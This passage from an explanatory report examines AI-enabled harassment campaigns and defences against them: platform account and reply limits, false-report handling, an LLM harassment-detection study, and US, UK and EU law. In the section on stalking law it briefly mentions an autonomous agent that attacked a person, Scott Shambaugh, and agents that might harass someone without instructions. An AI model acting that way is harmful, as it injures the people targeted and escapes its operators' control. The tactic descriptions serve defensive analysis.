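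Delaying a model's release helps most when defenders can use the time to fix something. Software companies can fix the flaws that a new model finds before hackers get access to it. Potential targets of harassment campaigns can't prepare in the same way, though platforms could use the time to improve their defences, and the developer might discover that its model generates fake nude images of people on request.

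Limits on new releases would come too late to prevent abusive text, because suitable models are already on thousands of computers. A ban on better ones would give up most of the benefits of openness to prevent a small amount of additional harm. Limits make more sense for models that reproduce real people's likenesses without their consent, and for models built to undress people in images. These have few legitimate uses, and a hosting site can remove them without restricting general-purpose models.

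Autonomous agents are the hardest case. An open-weight model that could research a target, run dozens of accounts and adapt to the target's replies for months would give a lone harasser abilities that older models don't. But those abilities would also make the model useful to almost everyone else, so a developer could not remove them without ruining the product.

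## Platform rules, help for targets, and the law

A harasser who runs a suitable model at home still needs accounts, a way to reach the target and some confidence that the police won't intervene. Platforms, targets and lawmakers can make each of these harder to get without knowing whether a model wrote a message, or which one.

### Limits on new accounts

Verifying a fake account on X costs about 10 cents, so a platform probably gains more by limiting what new accounts can do than by trying to make them expensive. Suppose the platform stops new accounts from replying to strangers for a week and removes 80% of the fake ones in that time. A harasser who wants 500 working accounts then has to open 2,500, which raises the cost from $50 to $250. The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the extra $200, because some people will have calmed down by the time their accounts are ready. A patient stalker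 or a state team would avoid the delay by opening accounts in advance.

Honest newcomers have to wait too. Someone who joins a platform to answer a false accusation would have to wait a week while it spread. A woman who opens an anonymous account after leaving a violent partner looks much like a harasser opening a spare account.

A limit on unanswered messages inconveniences ordinary users less, because few people have a good reason to write twice to a stranger who hasn't replied. Since 2023, Instagram has let a stranger send only one message, without pictures, until the recipient accepts. Under a rule like this, a harasser who sends a message every ten minutes for 30 days would need 4,320 accounts instead of one, or $432 in verifications. There seems to be no public measurement of how much harassment the rule prevents, and it doesn't restrict people the target has already accepted, such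 as a former partner.

### Identity and humanity checks

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to comment. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments, 13.9% of the total in 2007, fell by only about one percentage point the next year. Many abusers apparently don't mind a website knowing who they are. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of some 35 million users of two popular services, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. The rule predates cheap AI-run accounts. Even if identity checks hardly deter people from insulting each other, they might still stop one person from posing as five hundred.

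A humanity check aims to limit each person to one account on a website. An issuer gives each person one digital credential, and the holder can prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name. The website receives a code that is always the same for that person, so it can refuse them a second account. Each website receives a different code, so companies can't use the codes to match a person's accounts across sites. The issuer has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials, usually by inspecting documents or scanning a part of the body. People without documents could lose access, and dissidents would have to trust the issuer. Harassers could buy or borrow other people's credentials, and a stalker who needs only one account would pass the check.

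X sells verified badges instead. At the $8 a month it has charged in the United States, badges for 500 accounts would cost $4,000 a month, far more than most people with a private grudge would spend. But X also gives paying accounts' replies more prominence, which makes a harasser who can pay more visible and people who can't pay easier to overlook.

Britain's Online Safety Act takes a less drastic approach. It still allows anonymous accounts, but requires the largest services to let adults verify their identity if they wish, and to let users, including targets of harassment, filter out everyone who hasn't. The duty covers only services that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has placed in the Act's top category.

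### Reply controls and rules against pile-ons

X lets people restrict replies to accounts they follow, accounts they mention or accounts with a badge. When the company, then called Twitter, tested such controls in 2020, it reported that they prevented an average of three potentially abusive replies and led to one additional abusive post quoting the original. In June 2026, Ofcom told platforms to provide strong blocking tools and let users disable comments, according to Mobile News' *Dating and social apps face tough new Ofcom safety rules*.

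These controls stop a harasser from reaching someone directly, however many accounts the harasser owns. A private person loses little by using them, but a journalist who closes replies also shuts out sources and corrections, and a politician shuts out voters. The people whom organised campaigns target most often therefore have the most to lose by using them.

Platforms can also ban the campaign itself. In 2021 Meta announced that it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at high risk of physical harm, such as dissidents, even if each post was within its rules. For everyone else, the policy covered objectionable mass harassment in private messages and on personal profiles. Such a rule suits machine-written abuse because varying the wording doesn't help the attacker get around it. It also gives the company wide discretion, since a real crowd of angry customers can look coordinated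 too. Meta has published examples of networks it removed, but these can't show how many campaigns it missed or how many real crowds it removed by mistake.

### False reports

Harassers can abuse any reporting system. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), a study of how the women's media group WAM! reviewed harassment reports, describes "false flaggers" who reported accounts to silence them. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes false reports that harm a person from those that swamp a system until its operators can't recognise the true ones. Swamping a system works best with many varied reports, which a language model can generate.

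The campaign against the dissident Hui Bo combined thousands of claimed reports with accounts that impersonated him. Meta described much the same method in December 2021, when it removed a network in Vietnam that had filed false complaints against government critics. Some of the network's members had set up accounts in a critic's name and then reported the critic's real account as fake.

The simplest defence is to stop suspending accounts based only on the number of reports. If a hundred complaints can suspend an account automatically, silencing someone on X costs about $10 in account verifications. A platform can instead weigh reports by how often each reporter has been right before, so that reports from a hundred new accounts have almost no effect. This also discounts reports from real targets who have never reported anything before, so a person still has to read first reports of serious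 threats. Having a person review any suspension of a long-established account would also help, but it would slow action when the account's owner really is the abuser.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to nearly all platforms since 2024. It requires them to warn anyone who often files plainly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing that person's complaints if they continue. It also gives users a right to reasons and an appeal when a platform removes their posts. The first rule works against one person who files repeatedly, but not against five hundred accounts that file one complaint each. The appeal is more useful to a target in Hui's position, though it comes after the removal has already done harm.

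### Blocklists, helpers and records

Targets have also built their own defences. On Bluesky, anyone can publish a list of accounts, and other users can block everyone on it at once. Shared lists spread the work of finding abusers. They are effective against a stable group that attacks one person after another, but much less so against a harasser who keeps opening new accounts. They also include some people by mistake, and nobody has a duty to correct this. During Gamergate, one list automatically blocked accounts that followed several of the campaign's prominent supporters, so it was bound to block some people who were only curious.

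Friends can read messages for a target. Squadbox, which MIT researchers built in 2018, sent a person's email first to chosen friends, who decided what to pass on. Block Party offered something similar on Twitter until 2023, when Twitter sharply raised its charges for outside software. A friend can judge context better than a classifier can, for example when deciding whether a mention of a school is a threat. But the friend has to read the abuse, and the target has to let someone else see private messages.

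Helpers can also keep a record for the police. They should save each message and its link before anyone reports the post, because a successful report may remove it. Software could do much of the collecting and group the messages by sender without the target reading them, provided it keeps the originals as well as its summaries. The first reports in James Strahler's case went to a local police department and a county sheriff, who referred them to the FBI, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*).

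Many people never report abuse. In a survey in *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), people who hadn't reported abuse said it was not severe enough (20 respondents), they had got used to it (15), they didn't know they could report it (9) or they couldn't do so anonymously (7). Another 28 respondents had stopped using the platform where it happened, which protects them from further messages there but is often what the harasser wanted.

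### AI assistance in private messages

An AI assistant could warn a target about a message or help them answer it. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on real conversations. Twenty-six adolescents aged 12 to 18, some at risk of suicide, donated 80,053 Instagram messages. Annotators labelled 14,604 of these, reading the ten messages before each one. The researchers then set aside the donors' own messages and three others they used as examples, leaving 7,525 messages, of which 40 were harassment.

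Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, was the detector and received up to 50 earlier messages as context. If it flagged a message, a second pass with more cautious instructions checked the decision.

| Method | Harassing messages caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with context | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| Older toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |
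| Thirty classifiers voting | 16 | 82 | 16% |

The model's accuracy was 98.3%, lower than the 99.5% a program that never flagged anything would have scored. Context clearly helped, but the model still missed 16 of the 40 messages it should have flagged, mostly indirect ones, and more than four in five of its warnings were wrong. These figures may overstate its performance, because Lu and colleagues refined the model's instructions on the same messages they used to test it.

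People also found the task hard. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but nearly all the messages were harmless, so they would have agreed very often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.112, which implies that e was about 96.8%. A third person settled the disagreements, but the "right" answers in the table still rest on labels that the two annotators agreed on only slightly more often than expected by chance.

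In the second part of the study, the same model chose a strategy for answering, such as showing empathy or warning of consequences, and wrote one or two short messages in a teenager's style. Three young adults compared these with what the donors had actually done in 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged the AI's replies more helpful in 80.2% of cases, excluding two ties, but overwhelmingly preferred the teenagers' own replies for how natural they sounded. They thought ignoring the message would have been better in only 17.1% of the cases to which the question applied.

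The 80.2% figure should be treated with some caution. The evaluators' agreement on the comparisons rose from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.98 after they met four times to discuss disagreements, so the final ratings are close to one shared opinion. Annotators had also found only 41 harassing messages sent to the donors, so at least 59 of the 100 cases came from the model's flags. If those flags were right as rarely as in the test, around 48 of the 59 cases were not harassment by the annotators' standard, and a calm reply to a joke or a quarrel is easier to write than a calm reply to harassment.

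Nobody sent the replies, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped anyone. A reply may calm a classmate, but it shows a stalker that the target is reading and gives an automated harasser something to respond to. In a campaign, the detector is probably more useful than the replies, because it can sort messages so that a helper reads the worst ones first.

### What the law covers

Harassment laws put some duties on offenders and others on platforms, and they treat sexual images very differently from messages. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026.

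| | Duties on offenders | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| US, sexual images | Take It Down Act: no publishing, or threatening to publish, without consent | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request |
| US, messages | Federal and state laws on stalking and threats | No general duty to remove |
| UK, sexual images | Offences of creating and sharing; a 2026 Act adds making or supplying "nudification" tools | Online Safety Act; the 2026 Act adds a 48-hour limit |
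| UK, messages | Offences of harassment, stalking and threatening communications | Online Safety Act: reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it |
| EU, sexual images | A directive requires national offences by June 2027 | Digital Services Act: act on reports of illegal content |
| EU, messages | The same directive, for cyberstalking and cyber-harassment | Digital Services Act, as for images |

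### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, whether the picture is real or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture, so an obvious cartoon isn't covered. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or was intended to. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. For threatening to publish a forgery, the maximum is 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor.

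The Act does not make it an offence to create the picture or a likeness model. It also doesn't define "publish", so a court could decide either way on whether sending a picture to one person counts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). This matters because harassers often send pictures to one person at a time, and a single message to the target's mother or employer can cause most of the harm.

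Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture and a statement that the person didn't consent. This could save targets a lot of work when the same pictures are reposted. James Florence allegedly posted 128 images 687 times on one forum, and under this rule 128 requests might have covered all the posts. But a likeness model can produce a new picture every minute, and because these aren't identical copies, the target has to find and report each one.

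The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Before the deadline, it wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. It opened a complaints site on the day of the deadline (FTC, 2026). Newsroom America reported the next day that a dozen websites had received warning letters. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to complain if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours. A complaint can lead to action against the platform, but it is not a way for the target to sue.

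Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act in few publicised cases. Strahler, the first person convicted under it, had harassed at least six women and sent a fake video of one of them to her co-workers. His 15-year sentence is weak evidence of how courts will punish violations of the Act, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, which carry much longer terms.

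### Objections to the removal duty

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the removal duty threatens lawful speech. The criminal offences exclude pictures of public concern, but the removal rules contain no such exception and no penalty for requests made in bad faith. A small site has 48 hours to decide and is legally protected if it removes too much, so it has a strong incentive to delete before checking. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, adds that even US copyright law, which critics have long accused of encouraging wrongful removals, lets people contest complaints about what they posted and penalises false complaints.

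Supporters reply that state laws left targets with little help when a website was based elsewhere, and that many of those laws didn't cover AI-made pictures. The House of Representatives passed the Act by 409 votes to 2. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states had upheld similar criminal laws against free-speech challenges as of May 2025, but none of those laws had a removal duty like the Act's. Some lawyers for victims think even 48 hours is too long. In IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, Hanna Basha asked why the limit in a similar British proposal wasn't 24 or 12 hours, and said many victims can't find where to report.

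Congress could reduce wrongful removals without extending the deadline by letting the person who posted a picture ask for it to be restored afterwards, and by penalizing people who lie in a removal request. These safeguards would matter for harassment in particular, because a group that files false reports against a dissident could also file false removal requests. The appeal process would have to hide the target's contact details, or an abuser could post a picture and then contest its removal to learn the target's new address.

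EFF also warns that encrypted messaging services may receive requests to remove pictures they can't see. The Act excludes email but doesn't mention encryption. But it requires only reasonable compliance, so a company could argue that it can't reasonably be expected to remove pictures it can't find.

### Stalking and threats

No American law sets a similar deadline for messages. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users write, so the law on written abuse mainly concerns the sender.

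The federal stalking law applies to anyone who, intending to harass or intimidate, uses the internet for a course of conduct that causes substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of serious injury. Two acts can be enough if they show a continuing purpose. The law suits a campaign run by one person with many accounts because it applies to the pattern of conduct rather than to each message. A separate law makes it a crime to send a threat of injury across state lines.

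The First Amendment limits both. In 2023 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer and opened new accounts when she blocked him. The court ruled that when a case is based on threats, prosecutors must prove that the sender at least knowingly ignored a substantial risk that the messages would seem threatening. Someone who sets a model to write threats would struggle to deny knowing of that risk. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might be able to deny it, because they said they hadn't read the post before it appeared. If an agent starts harassing a person without instructions, nobody may have the intent that the stalking law requires.

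### Britain and the European Union

British law goes further on both images and messages. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of people using them for crimes such as harassment, stalking and threats. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Creating an intimate deepfake has been a crime since 6 February 2026, even if the maker never shows it to anyone.

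The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, adds a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images. It also introduces personal criminal liability for failing to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a new offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool that can generate fake intimate images. "Adapting" could well include fine-tuning an image model to undress people, which would make this the law in the table most relevant to altered models. A summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a right for stalking victims to learn the perpetrator's identity, though this helps only once the police know it.

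Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect. British governments often bring parts of an Act into force later, so some of the new duties may not apply yet.

Enforcement is at an early stage. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes. In October, Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) reported that X had submitted its first quarterly account of how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content. Much abuse of individuals is neither hate nor terror content, so good results in that account wouldn't show that X protects the target of a personal harassment campaign.

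Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the tools and Grok but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. General image models can also produce nudes, so a ban has to distinguish tools made for undressing people from tools that someone could misuse that way.

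The EU directive on violence against women, adopted in 2024, gives member states until 14 June 2027 to create the offences it describes, so until then targets must rely on existing national law. One offence is publishing sexual images manipulated to depict a real person, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Another, cyber-harassment, includes repeated threats that make someone seriously fear for their safety, publishing a person's details to incite others to harm them, and joining others in public threats or insults likely to cause serious psychological harm.

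The last of these fits a human mob better than an automated campaign, because one person who runs a hundred accounts has not joined with anyone else. If the messages are insulting but not threatening, the part on repeated threats may not apply either. Countries can write broader offences than the directive requires, and they will need to if they want to cover automated campaigns.

### Where the law doesn't reach

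Harassers abroad are hard, but not always impossible, to prosecute. In June 2026 American authorities seized two web domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, including journalists and legislators. According to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey), Italian police had reported the site, American investigators shared evidence with France under an international treaty, and French police arrested someone in Nice. But the site was enormous and the three governments were friendly, and few governments would make the same effort for a teacher who receives threats from an anonymous account overseas.

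A government that runs a harassment campaign won't hand over its own staff, so the Chinese police officers whom the United States charged in 2023 risk arrest only if they travel abroad. Platforms can still remove their accounts, and police in the target's country can warn the target and investigate any accomplices there.

Abuse made up of lawful messages, such as a hundred polite complaints to the target's employer, is harder still to prosecute. A stalking or harassment law may apply if one person sent them all, because the sender's purpose and persistence count, but if a hundred people sent one each, usually none of them has committed an offence. A harasser who uses AI to imitate a crowd is therefore easier to prosecute than a real crowd, if the police can discover that one person sent all the messages.

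France has tried to close the gap for crowds of real people. Since 2018, a person who sends a single abusive message can be guilty of harassment if they know others are doing the same to the same victim, even without any agreement. In 2021 a Paris court convicted 11 people over the abuse of a teenager known as Mila, who had criticised Islam in a video. The law still requires abuse that damages the victim's life or health, and it holds each person partly responsible for what strangers wrote. A version that covered polite complaints would also cover petitions and consumer boycotts.
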